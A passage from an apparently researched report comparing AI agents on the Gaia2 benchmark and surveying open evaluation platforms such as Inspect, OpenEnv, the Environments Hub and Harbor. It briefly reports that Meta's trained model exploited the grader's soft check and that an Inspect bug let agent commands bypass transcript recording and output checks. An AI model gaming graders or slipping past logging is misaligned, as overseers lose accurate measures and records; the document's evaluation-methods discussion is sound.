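| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Grok-4 | 8.8 | 57.5 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.8 | 14.4 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 7.4 |

The overall score is the average of the scores for the seven groups. GPT-5 (high) came first overall and led three of the five groups of human-written scenarios: execution, search and ambiguity. It came just behind Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking on adaptability. GPT-5 passed almost 80% of the search scenarios but none of the time scenarios. Kimi-K2 was the best open model.

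Server problems may have lowered some of Grok-4's scores. *ARE* attributes the model's uneven results to its specialisation in search, but Froger and colleagues report that xAI's servers often returned empty responses, which made the results highly variable. Grok-4's standard errors match a single run instead of three, so its scores are less certain than the other models'.

The scaffold also discarded a model's private reasoning after each step, leaving only a short written thought. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit GPT-5 and Claude, which can carry their reasoning from one tool call to the next.

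The Gaia2 paper says that an average annotator can solve every scenario, although people took longer than the models, partly because they worked through ARE's interface. This isn't a measured human score like GAIA's 92%. Annotators had to agree on a solution before a scenario entered the benchmark, and this removed many scenarios that people would have got wrong.

### Why GPT-5 scored zero on time

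As GPT-5's reasoning increased across three settings, its execution score rose from 31.9% to 52.7% to 69.2%, but its time score fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to zero. Reasoning uses up simulated time, so a model that reasons for longer can make a better decision but miss the deadline for acting on it.

In the cab example, the agent has to order a cab three minutes after messaging the colleagues, and the verifier accepts an order up to 25 seconds late. Suppose the agent waits exactly three minutes, then makes one call to check for replies and another to order the cab. If the two calls take the same time, each can take at most about 12 seconds. A model that thinks for 20 seconds before each call will miss the deadline, even if it does everything else correctly.

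Meta's team repeated the time scenarios in ARE's instant mode, where every action takes one simulated second. GPT-5 (high)'s score rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 therefore made better decisions than Claude on these scenarios but took too long. Weaker models gained less because they often chose the wrong actions anyway.

This change alone would raise GPT-5's overall score from 42.1% to about 47%:

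(69.2 + 79.6 + 51.9 + 40.4 + 34.4 + 35.4 + 17.9) ÷ 7 = 47.0

Claude 4 Sonnet's score would rise from 34.8% to 37.5%. The full effect of instant mode would probably be larger, because the noise and Agent2Agent groups also include modified time scenarios.

The default score is more useful for choosing an assistant today, because a correct action, such as ordering a cab, is no use if it comes too late. The instant score is better for comparing what models can work out, since the same model may run faster on next year's hardware. Even in instant mode, GPT-5 failed almost two thirds of the scenarios in the time category, so speed was not its only problem.

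Long reasoning also affected tasks without tight deadlines. When Meta's team limited each run to 30 minutes, GPT-5 (high) lost about 10 points on execution and 20 on search.

### Was the scaffold to blame?

The ReAct loop makes one tool call at a time. Some time scenarios require several actions within a narrow window, which *ARE* says may be impossible with this loop.

Froger and colleagues therefore tried a scaffold that let models request several tool calls at once. GPT-5 (low) finished execution scenarios 435 seconds faster on average and wrote about 5,100 fewer tokens, but its score fell by one point. On time scenarios it finished 207 seconds faster, but its score fell by 1.3 points. The other models' time scores rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Froger and colleagues conclude that the main limits lie in the models, not the scaffold.

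That conclusion is too broad. The experiment shows that parallel tool calls alone don't help much, but the new scaffold still couldn't react to an event until the model finished thinking. The published comparison also leaves out GPT-5 (high), the model that would benefit most from extra speed.

Later results show that other changes to the scaffold can shift the same model's score by 35 points. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* tests several scaffolds on 128 Gaia2 scenarios. With Gemini 3 Flash, the paper's own system, POrchestra, scores highest at 53.9%, and a ReAct loop scores 46.9%. AutoAgents, which assigns roles and fixes a plan before work starts, scores lowest at 18.8% and fails every adaptability scenario.

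POrchestra has a lead agent that gives parts of the task to worker agents. A worker that has a problem can pause, ask the lead for different instructions or more tools, and then continue with its memory intact. In one scenario, the user wants a cab only if a client confirms a booking within three minutes. After the worker sends the confirmation email, a message arrives from someone else, and the worker asks the lead what to do. The lead tells it to ignore the message if it is irrelevant and keep watching for the client's reply, and gives it the tools for the next step.

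### Teams of agents

In Agent2Agent scenarios, the main agent can't use the phone's apps directly. An *app agent* controls each app, and the main agent sends it instructions and relies on its reports. In the standard test, all the agents use the same model.

Strong models did much worse when working as a team in the Agent2Agent scenarios. These scenarios come equally from the five original groups, so a model's average over those groups is a reasonable comparison. GPT-5 (high) averaged 48.2% on the original groups but scored 17.9% on Agent2Agent. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 37.6% to 27.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick rose slightly, from 7.3% to 9.2%.

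GPT-5's slowness may explain part of its drop. It scored 24.6% with low reasoning effort, better than with high effort. The only other group where low effort did better was time. A message to an app agent can start another series of slow model calls, so delays add up. Froger and colleagues didn't run this group in instant mode, which would have tested the explanation.

A team with Llama 4 Maverick in both roles passed 8.5% of the scenarios, and one with Claude 4 Sonnet in both roles passed 29.3%. The two mixed teams passed 16.2% and 18.3%, so replacing Llama with Claude in either role roughly doubled the score.

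It's unclear from the paper whether the stronger model should lead or carry out the work, because the table and text contradict each other on which mixed team got which score. The scores are only two points apart, so neither arrangement has a large advantage. Each role seems to matter, since the team needs both a good plan and app agents that can follow it.

Froger and colleagues also varied the share of apps that had their own agents. As the share rose, Llama made fewer errors per tool call and gained more from repeated attempts, but Claude's results did not improve relative to the tokens it used. A weaker model may benefit from dealing with one app at a time instead of choosing among 101 tools, while a stronger model can already choose among them and only uses more tokens on the extra messages. This explanation would also fit POrchestra's results, since its workers receive only the tools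 they need, but neither paper isolates the effect.

### What a success costs

Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 (low) had almost the same overall score, 34.8% and 34.6%. Claude cost roughly three times as much per scenario but was much faster. Of the two, GPT-5 (low) is therefore the better choice for a user with a small budget, and Claude for one with an urgent task, a difference that a ranking by accuracy alone would miss.

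Prices per token don't show these differences either. Claude cost slightly more to run than GPT-5 (high), even though it wrote fewer tokens per step. *Gaia2 Leaderboard Update* (2025), a post from the benchmark's team, attributes this to Claude taking more steps, since the model has to reread the record of earlier steps at each one. These records reached 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, so reading them accounted for most of the cost.

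More reasoning doesn't always cost more. With thinking switched on, Claude and the open model Qwen3-235B wrote more at each step but chose better tool calls and needed fewer steps. Claude's score rose by three points at about the same cost, while Qwen's rose by four points and its cost per successful task fell.

*ARE* argues that benchmarks should report results relative to cost, for instance as success per dollar. Users pay for completed tasks, and comparing model sizes or raw computing power is a poor guide to what they will get for their money.

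Success per dollar is useful alongside a score but is a poor replacement for it. Suppose one agent passes 20% of tasks at 5 cents per task and another passes 42% at 20 cents per task. The first achieves four successes per dollar and the second about two. But out of 100 tasks, the first fails 80, which a person then has to find and fix. If each failure costs the user even $1 of time, the second agent is cheaper overall, at $78 for 100 tasks including failures, compared with $85 for the first.

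Meta's team also publishes a curve for each model that avoids this problem by showing how many scenarios the model solved for less than a given amount. A reader can pick a budget and see which model solved the most. In the October 2025 update, for example, GPT-OSS 120B led at the smallest budgets. All the curves eventually flatten, so beyond some point a larger budget produced almost no extra successes with this scaffold.

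### How far the gap had closed by late 2026

Papers from 2026 often use only some of Gaia2's groups, and which groups a paper uses can by itself change a score a lot. The table shows what GPT-5 (high) would have scored in 2025 on each selection, with every group weighted equally.

| Groups | Used in | GPT-5 (high), 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | Froger and colleagues | 42.1% |
| Execution, search, adaptability, time | *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* | 47.3% |
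| The five original groups | *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* | 48.2% |
| Execution, search | *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* | 74.4% |

A newer score of 50% could therefore be an improvement of eight points or a drop of 24. The closest match to the 2025 results is *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, from October 2026, which also uses a ReAct loop and counts single attempts:

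| System | Execution | Search | Adaptability | Time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 69.2% | 79.6% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ReAct | 50.0% | 84.4% | 28.1% | 25.0% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ReAct | 37.5% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 28.1% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, POrchestra | 59.4% | 87.5% | 46.9% | 28.1% | 55.5% |

The two newer models roughly match GPT-5's average with a ReAct loop. They do worse than GPT-5 on execution but pass about a quarter of the scenarios in the time group, where it passed none. POrchestra scores 55.5% across these four groups, about eight points above GPT-5 and 45 points short of a perfect score.

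That is only a rough estimate. The newer systems attempted 32 scenarios per group, so each scenario is worth three points. The 95% confidence interval for POrchestra's average is about 47% to 64%, which just includes GPT-5's score. The improvement on the time scenarios is much clearer, since GPT-5 (high) failed on every attempt. The 55.5% also isn't the result of DeepSeek alone, because Gemini 3 Flash was the lead agent.

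The 128 scenarios come from Gaia2-mini, Meta's smaller version of the benchmark, which may be harder than the full set. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2% on it without added noise, but averaged 37.6% over the five full groups. More importantly, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are small, cheap models. Their results show that performance close to the 2025 leader's has become cheaper, but the best models of 2026 would probably score higher.

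*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026) tested three larger models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini scored lowest, with 62.2%. In 2025, GPT-5 (high) averaged 60.3% on the same four groups (execution, search, ambiguity and adaptability). Comparing these two scores can't show how much models have improved, because *OmnilingualGAIA2* counts a scenario as solved if any of three runs passes, while GPT-5's score is for single attempts.

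In August 2026, Caciolai and colleagues at Meta left the time, noise and Agent2Agent groups for later work, explaining that leading agents were furthest from solving them even in English. These three groups most distinguish Gaia2 from earlier benchmarks.

### Other scaffolds, judges and languages

*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* provides the clearest example of a misleading comparison. In its method, an agent writes down a lesson after each task, and a model later selects the lessons that suit a new task. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, the method raises the score from 48.3% to 56.1%. Both figures are higher than GPT-5 (high)'s overall score of 42.1%, but they cover only execution and search, where GPT-5 (high) averaged 74.4%.

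The method can still be useful, because the lessons made the agent more consistent. The share of scenarios it passed in all three runs rose by 8.3 points on execution and 10.6 on search. But the test had only 48 execution and 28 search scenarios, and GPT-5-mini also judged the agents' messages.

Results can still be compared after a change of judge if someone checks the effect of the change. Caciolai and colleagues replaced Llama 3.3 70B, the verifier's original language model, with GPT-OSS 120B, which Meta's software had also adopted by then. The two models' verdicts on the same runs were almost identical, with an agreement of 0.981 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That result doesn't extend to other judges, such as GPT-5-mini.

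In the same study, agreement between the whole verifier and people's verdicts was only 0.71 to 0.73 on English runs. It was at least 0.93 on the runs where the language model had to judge some text, so most of the disagreement must come from the verifier's fixed rules. For example, linguists who read some of the runs found that the rule that counts actions fails agents that make a harmless mistake and correct it.

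The scaffold, or agent program, also differed between models. Caciolai and colleagues ran most models in OpenClaw, but they switched Kimi 2.6 to OpenCode because it scored near zero in OpenClaw. With OpenCode, Kimi beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in English. The OpenClaw score alone would have greatly understated Kimi's ability to use a phone.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a version of Gaia2 that runs either Meta's original agent or standard command-line agents. To check that the conversion hadn't changed the benchmark, the developers compared the original agent's results on 100 scenarios in both versions, with two trials in each. The check supports comparisons that use the original agent, but a score from a different agent still reflects both the new model and the new scaffold.

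Caciolai and colleagues machine-translated the requests, the phones' contents and the expected answers into ten languages, keeping the scaffold and judge the same. All seven agents did worse than in English, with drops ranging from 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 for a small Qwen model. In the other languages, agents looked up more information but made fewer changes.

Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of that gap to the agents and the rest to the test itself, with 35% due to faulty translations and 10% to the verifier. If those shares are right and are similar for every model, Gemini's own shortcomings would account for about five of its 8.8 points.

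### Limits of the benchmark

Time scenarios last at most five minutes, which keeps them practical to write and run. They can test whether an agent reacts within seconds, but not whether it remembers on Thursday to do something the user mentioned on Monday. The short limit also makes slow reasoning look especially harmful, because a model that needs a minute to think would miss many of these deadlines but could manage a reminder for next week.

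Gaia2 doesn't explicitly test long-term memory, planning over days or learning from experience. Every scenario starts afresh, and an agent can look up anything it has forgotten. *ARE* suggests testing memory with the same phones by letting an agent study all their contents in advance, then forbidding it to read anything during the task. The platform can also simulate days of activity, but someone would have to write suitable scenarios.

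The messages on the phones are machine-written and may be tidier than a real person's, and the requests are unusually precise. In adaptability scenarios, the user states in advance what the agent may do if the situation changes, for example if a friend prefers another flat. Real users rarely foresee such changes. An assistant that does well on Gaia2 might therefore do worse with a user who explains less.

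The search scenarios left models less room to improve from the start. *ARE* reports that annotators soon struggled to write search questions that leading models couldn't answer. By October 2026, POrchestra had passed 87.5% of the search scenarios, so they may soon stop distinguishing the best agents.

Meta's team writes that Gaia2 is not an "AGI-level" benchmark, meaning a system could solve it without general intelligence. They describe the abilities it tests as necessary but not sufficient for a general-purpose agent. They expected scores to rise quickly once developers trained models on such tasks.

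Researchers have begun training models on Gaia2 scenarios. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* trains eight copies of a model for up to 90 hours each, and *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* trains lead agents on 512 scenarios. Both papers test on scenarios that were not used in training. But all 800 original scenarios are public, and every phone has the same 101 tools, so a future model could score well partly because it has practised on this particular phone. Testing it in a new ARE environment with different apps would show how much of the skill carries over.

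## Other open platforms: Inspect, OpenEnv, the Environments Hub and Harbor

ARE comes with its own phone, clock and verifier. Many developers need more general software that can run GAIA questions, programming tasks and tests of their own product. Four open projects offer this, and all were in active development in the second half of 2026. Inspect is mainly for testing agents. OpenEnv, the Environments Hub and Harbor are also for training them, so a developer can easily train a model on the same tasks later used to test it.

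### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, develops Inspect with Meridian Labs. Inspect is a harness, first released in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide divides an evaluation into three parts:

- The *dataset* contains the tasks, usually with the right answers.
- The *solver* produces an answer. It can be a single call to a model or a complete agent.
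- The *scorer* grades the answer by comparing text, asking a model or running the developer's own code.

A developer can replace one part of an Inspect evaluation and keep the others. For example, the solver can be Inspect's own ReAct loop or a finished product such as Claude Code. Inspect works with more than 20 model providers and comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations, including GAIA.

### A GAIA question in Inspect

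An example question on Inspect's GAIA page involves a paper about AI regulation, submitted to arXiv in June 2022, that has a figure with three axes and a word at each end of each axis. The task is to find which of these six words describes a type of society in an article submitted to arXiv's "Physics and Society" section on 11 August 2016.

1. **Loading.** The developer types one command with the name of the benchmark and the model. Inspect downloads the questions from Hugging Face, which requires an approved account, and uses the validation set by default. It puts the question into a prompt and keeps the stored answer for the scorer.

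2. **Sandbox.** Inspect starts a Docker container, a small computer system sealed off from the developer's own. If the model runs a command that deletes every file, only the container suffers. But the agent still uses the live arXiv, so the container doesn't prevent changed pages or leaked answers from affecting the result.

3. **Agent loop.** The default agent has a command line, Python and a web browser. It has to find the first paper, read the six words in the figure, find the second article and see which word appears there. It may submit one answer, and Inspect stops it after 100 messages.

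4. **Scorer.** Inspect applies GAIA's official scoring function to the answer. The final score is the mean over all the questions.

5. **Log.** Inspect saves the agent's messages and tool calls, which the developer can read in a web page. If the answer is wrong, the log may show that the agent misread the figure or opened the wrong article. If it is right, the developer can check whether the agent found it in a copy of the dataset.

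Inspect can also run the test questions, but it can't grade them, so the developer has to upload the agent's answers to the leaderboard.

### OpenEnv

Meta's PyTorch team and Hugging Face launched OpenEnv in October 2025. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) defines an environment as everything an agent needs for a task, including tools and login details, "and nothing else". Developers can use the same environment to train an agent and later run it for real users.

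OpenEnv standardises how an agent's program connects to an environment. Its commands follow those of Gymnasium, a common library for reinforcement learning. The command `reset` starts a new attempt, `step` carries out one action, and `state` returns the current state. After each step, the agent's program receives an observation, a reward and a signal indicating whether the attempt is over.

For the arXiv question, `reset` could return the question, and each `step` could run a search and return the results. The last `step` would compare the submitted word with the stored answer and return a reward of 1 or 0. The environment contains the task and the tools, while the developer's own program runs the loop that chooses the actions. The grader is a *rubric*, which Hugging Face's *Concepts* describes as code inside the environment that calculates the reward. Developers can combine several rubrics,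 for instance by adding their weighted scores.

In June 2026 OpenEnv came under a committee of nine organisations, including Meta, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Prime Intellect. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) announced the change and called the project "a protocol layer, not a reward framework". The committee plans to let developers define rewards in other libraries and use OpenEnv only for the connection.

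Microsoft and RadixArk have since joined. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* warns that the software is experimental and that its commands may change. This instability is a bigger problem for a benchmark, whose results should stay comparable for years, than for a research team that uses the software to train only one model.

### The Environments Hub

Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models and sells computing services, runs the Environments Hub. The hub is a public collection of tasks for the company's open-source library, verifiers. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* reports more than 2,500 community environments.

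A *taskset* on Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* is a collection of tasks, each with its prompt, its files and the code that calculates the reward. To add the arXiv question, a developer would write a task with the question and a function that compares answers, then choose a model and a program to run the model in, such as Claude Code or Codex. Verifiers saves a *trace* of each attempt with the messages, rewards and errors.

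Prime Intellect calls the program that runs the model a "harness", though most of this software fits the definition of a scaffold. The company uses "environment" for the rules that set how many agents work on a task, in what order they work, and how they are judged. In ARE, the environment is the world in which the agent acts, so two teams that report they "changed the environment" could mean different things.

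The packages have version numbers, so a researcher can name the exact version used to produce a score. The library itself changes quickly. *Verifiers* (Brown, 2025) lists version 0.4.1 from 3 November 2026, followed by dozens of test builds that month.

### Harbor

Harbor comes from the makers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Harbor packages each task as a folder. According to its *Core Concepts*, a task consists of an instruction, a container and a test script. The developer picks an agent from a list that includes Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, or connects a new one. Harbor's own agent, Terminus-2, has only one tool, an interactive terminal.

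The test script checks the agent's work and writes the reward to a file. In the original Terminal-Bench, a program outside the task turned the test's output into a pass or a fail. Harbor moved this step into the task, so anyone who copies the task's folder also gets the complete grader.

A task's author can include a solution, which Harbor runs with an "Oracle agent". If the solution fails, either the solution or the test is broken.

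Shaw (2026), in *Harbor*, calls it the official harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0 and lists version 0.27.0 from 21 November 2026.

The four projects overlap but also work together. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* list includes benchmarks that Inspect runs through a Harbor adapter. Prime Intellect's library can load Harbor tasks, and OpenEnv's committee wants its connection to work with both. A developer can write a task once and use it on more than one platform.

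### How they compare with ARE

| Platform | Live or simulated world | Does the world change by itself? | Built for | Licence | Who may add tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARE | simulated phone, with optional real apps | yes, through scheduled events | testing and training | MIT | anyone who can write them in Python |
| Inspect | either; GAIA uses the live web | depends on the test; the web does | testing | MIT | anyone |
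| OpenEnv | either | depends on the environment | mainly training | BSD 3-Clause | anyone |
| Environments Hub | either | depends on the environment | testing and training | MIT for verifiers | anyone |
| Harbor | usually real software in a container | depends on the task | testing and training | Apache 2.0 | anyone |

All of these licences allow companies to use and change the software. Anyone can write a task and run it, but adding it to an official collection may require approval.

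Only ARE has a clock and scheduled events among its basic concepts. On other platforms, developers who want an email to arrive in the middle of a task have to build that themselves or connect to ARE, as the open framework MASEval does to run Gaia2. According to MASEval's documentation, a developer's own agent must collect new notifications before each model call and add them to the model's input. Otherwise, the agent may miss the email and score lower, even with the same model.

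### What open platforms improve

One argument for open platforms is that teams don't have to build and maintain their own harnesses. A team with its own harness also has to find all of its bugs itself. Quesma, a company that tests whether agents can compile open-source software, had built its benchmark from Go, Rust, Python and shell scripts. Quesma's *Migrating CompileBench to Harbor* describes this software as "a ball and chain" and gives maintenance as a reason for moving to Harbor.

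When one team finds a bug in a shared platform, everyone can get the fix. For example, a recent entry in Inspect's change log describes a fix for a bug that let an agent's commands bypass transcript recording and output checks. Many users would probably never have noticed this bug in their own results. But it affected everyone who used those versions, rather than a single team as in a private harness.

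Fixes to Inspect also mean that researchers who want to repeat a result need the exact version. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) lists 66 releases between 3 January and 20 May 2026, about one every two days.

Open logs may be the greatest benefit. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would help an agent solve more tasks. The UK AI Security Institute therefore increasingly analyses agents' transcripts too. Inspect includes tools that search them for refusals, faulty environments and signs that a model knows it is being tested. Other developers can also build on Inspect's log format. Transluce, for example, offers software that imports Inspect logs into its own analysis tool.

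Without the logs from Starace's experiment, the software fault that ended some of the runs would have looked like a weakness of two scaffolds.

Complete logs can be very large because each model call usually repeats all earlier messages. If every step adds one message, saving each call in full for a 100-step run means storing 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages instead of 100. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* reports that a newer format reduces storage about tenfold for typical agent benchmarks.

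For the same experiment, Starace used the GAIA scorer that comes with Inspect and published the code, the settings and an ordered list of the question IDs, so another researcher can run the same questions without rebuilding the test. But Starace planned to share the link to the logs of individual attempts only after the paper was accepted.

Inspect also couldn't yet combine Gemini's built-in Google search with other tools, so Starace changed the software locally. Someone who installs the same version without that change won't get the same test, but Starace describes the change in the paper, so others can reproduce it. Open platforms reduce the number of private variations and make them easier to report, though they don't eliminate them.

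### Training and testing on the same tasks

Meta's use of ARE's verdicts as a training reward is an example of *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the model succeeded. A developer can do this with any benchmark that has an automatic grader, by running the same tasks many times and using the scores to update the model.

Harbor's team released Terminal-Bench in May 2025 and was surprised that people used it for reinforcement learning and to produce examples for training other models. The team then designed Harbor to support such uses.

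Prime Intellect's *Environments* explains that the company's training software can train and evaluate a model in any verifiers environment. Hugging Face's *Exploring Environments Hub* found Terminal-Bench and AIME-25, a test based on a mathematics competition, in the same catalogue as word games for training. A developer could train a model on either benchmark and then report its score on that benchmark.

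How much this distorts a score depends on what the model learns. If it practises on GAIA's validation questions, it can earn rewards by memorising answers such as "White; 5876", and its score is then weak evidence of research ability. It may also learn to exploit the grader, as Meta's model did with ARE's soft check. But it may become better at using a command line, which users also want.

Between these cases is a skill that works only in one environment, such as familiarity with the apps on ARE's phone.

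The usual remedy is to withhold some tasks from training and publication. This deals with memorised answers, but it can't detect dependence on a familiar environment if the withheld tasks use the same one. Suppose a trained model passes 80% of the public tasks, 70% of equally hard withheld tasks and 50% of equally hard tasks in a new environment. Practice on the public tasks accounts for the 10-point drop, and familiarity with the environment accounts for the further 20-point drop. A developer who reports only the 70% would hide the 20-point drop.

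Withholding tasks also keeps outsiders from finding faulty questions, as it does with GAIA's test set. Harbor's plans include private registries, where benchmark makers could share tasks with selected testers. This would be a reasonable compromise if those testers included people who don't train models.

A newer problem is that companies also train models to use particular scaffolds. Hugging Face gives GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as examples and attributes some of the improvement in products like Codex and Claude Code to this training. Tests that use a neutral scaffold such as Terminus-2 may therefore understate what these models can do in the products people use. El Filali and Bedar describe a similar effect with prompts, where a model trained on one format may fail badly when a test uses another.

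Inspect and Harbor can both run Claude Code and Codex CLI, so an evaluator can test each model in the scaffold it was trained with. The result is probably closer to what users experience, but it measures the model and scaffold together.

### Defaults that become standards

A platform's default settings can become part of a benchmark without anyone justifying them. Inspect's version of GAIA limits an agent to 100 messages by default, a limit that isn't in GAIA's own rules. EvalScope, another open evaluation tool, adopted Inspect's message and time limits.

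If each tool call adds two messages, one for the request and one for the result, the limit allows slightly fewer than 50 calls. In Starace's experiment, the ReAct loop averaged 22 calls per Level 2 attempt, so the limit should rarely affect typical runs. It is more likely to stop long runs, which are probably most common at Level 3.

Default settings have affected published results. The scaffolds in Starace's experiment had unequal tools because of Inspect's standard browser. Starace also left the reasoning setting blank, which Inspect treats as "off". In Harbor, a blank setting leaves the agent's own default in place. Two teams could therefore test the same model with the setting blank, one in Inspect and one in Harbor, and end up comparing results with lengthy reasoning to results without it.

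When a model judges free text in Inspect, the model being tested grades its own answers unless the developer chooses another judge. Inspect's guide also includes an example of a hacking test that gives the agent three attempts, so it can try again after a wrong submission. GAIA's standard settings in Inspect use exact matching and one attempt, so neither issue applies. But a developer who allowed three attempts would no longer be measuring pass@1, because the agent would find out from the grader that its first answer was wrong.

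El Filali and Bedar point out that the European Union's AI Act requires some model providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools", but doesn't specify which ones. A widely used platform could become the standard for meeting this requirement simply because it is available.

Private harnesses have defaults too, and outsiders usually can't see them. On an open platform, anyone can find a questionable setting and test how much it matters. The objection is therefore a good reason to publish every setting with a score and to repeat the test with a different message limit or reasoning level, but a weaker reason to prefer private software.

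### Who runs the platform

Some platform owners also build models. When Prime Intellect launched the Environments Hub, it offered payments for certain environments. It said it had chosen the tasks deliberately and that they would help build its own open model, INTELLECT-3. The company also sells hosted training and evaluations, so it could benefit from tasks that suit its models and services. This is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't prove that any test on the hub is biased.

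OpenEnv's committee prevents any one company from making all the decisions, but several members, including Meta, Nvidia and Prime Intellect, build models themselves and so still have a conflict of interest. The UK AI Security Institute, which develops Inspect, doesn't sell models, so Inspect's neutrality is the easiest of the four to defend.

A platform can also give its owner information about competitors. By default, Harbor sends usage statistics under a random ID. These include model names and the average reward, but not task instructions or the names of private tasks. A company testing an unreleased model may still want to turn off this reporting, which takes one setting.

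Open licences can help answer these concerns because they allow anyone to copy the software and run it elsewhere. An independent organisation can also run the tests, as Princeton does with its Holistic Agent Leaderboard, but Princeton uses GAIA's public validation set. GAIA's official leaderboard withholds the answers, but developers run their own agents. The most trustworthy arrangement would be an independent host that runs the agents itself on withheld tasks, which neither leaderboard offers for GAIA.

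Even that wouldn't show what large AI companies do in their private environments. A model may do well on an open test because its developer trained it on similar private tasks, or poorly because the test's tools are unfamiliar. An independent host can withhold its own tasks, but it can't check what else a company has used for training. The company would have to disclose its training environments or let an outside auditor examine them.
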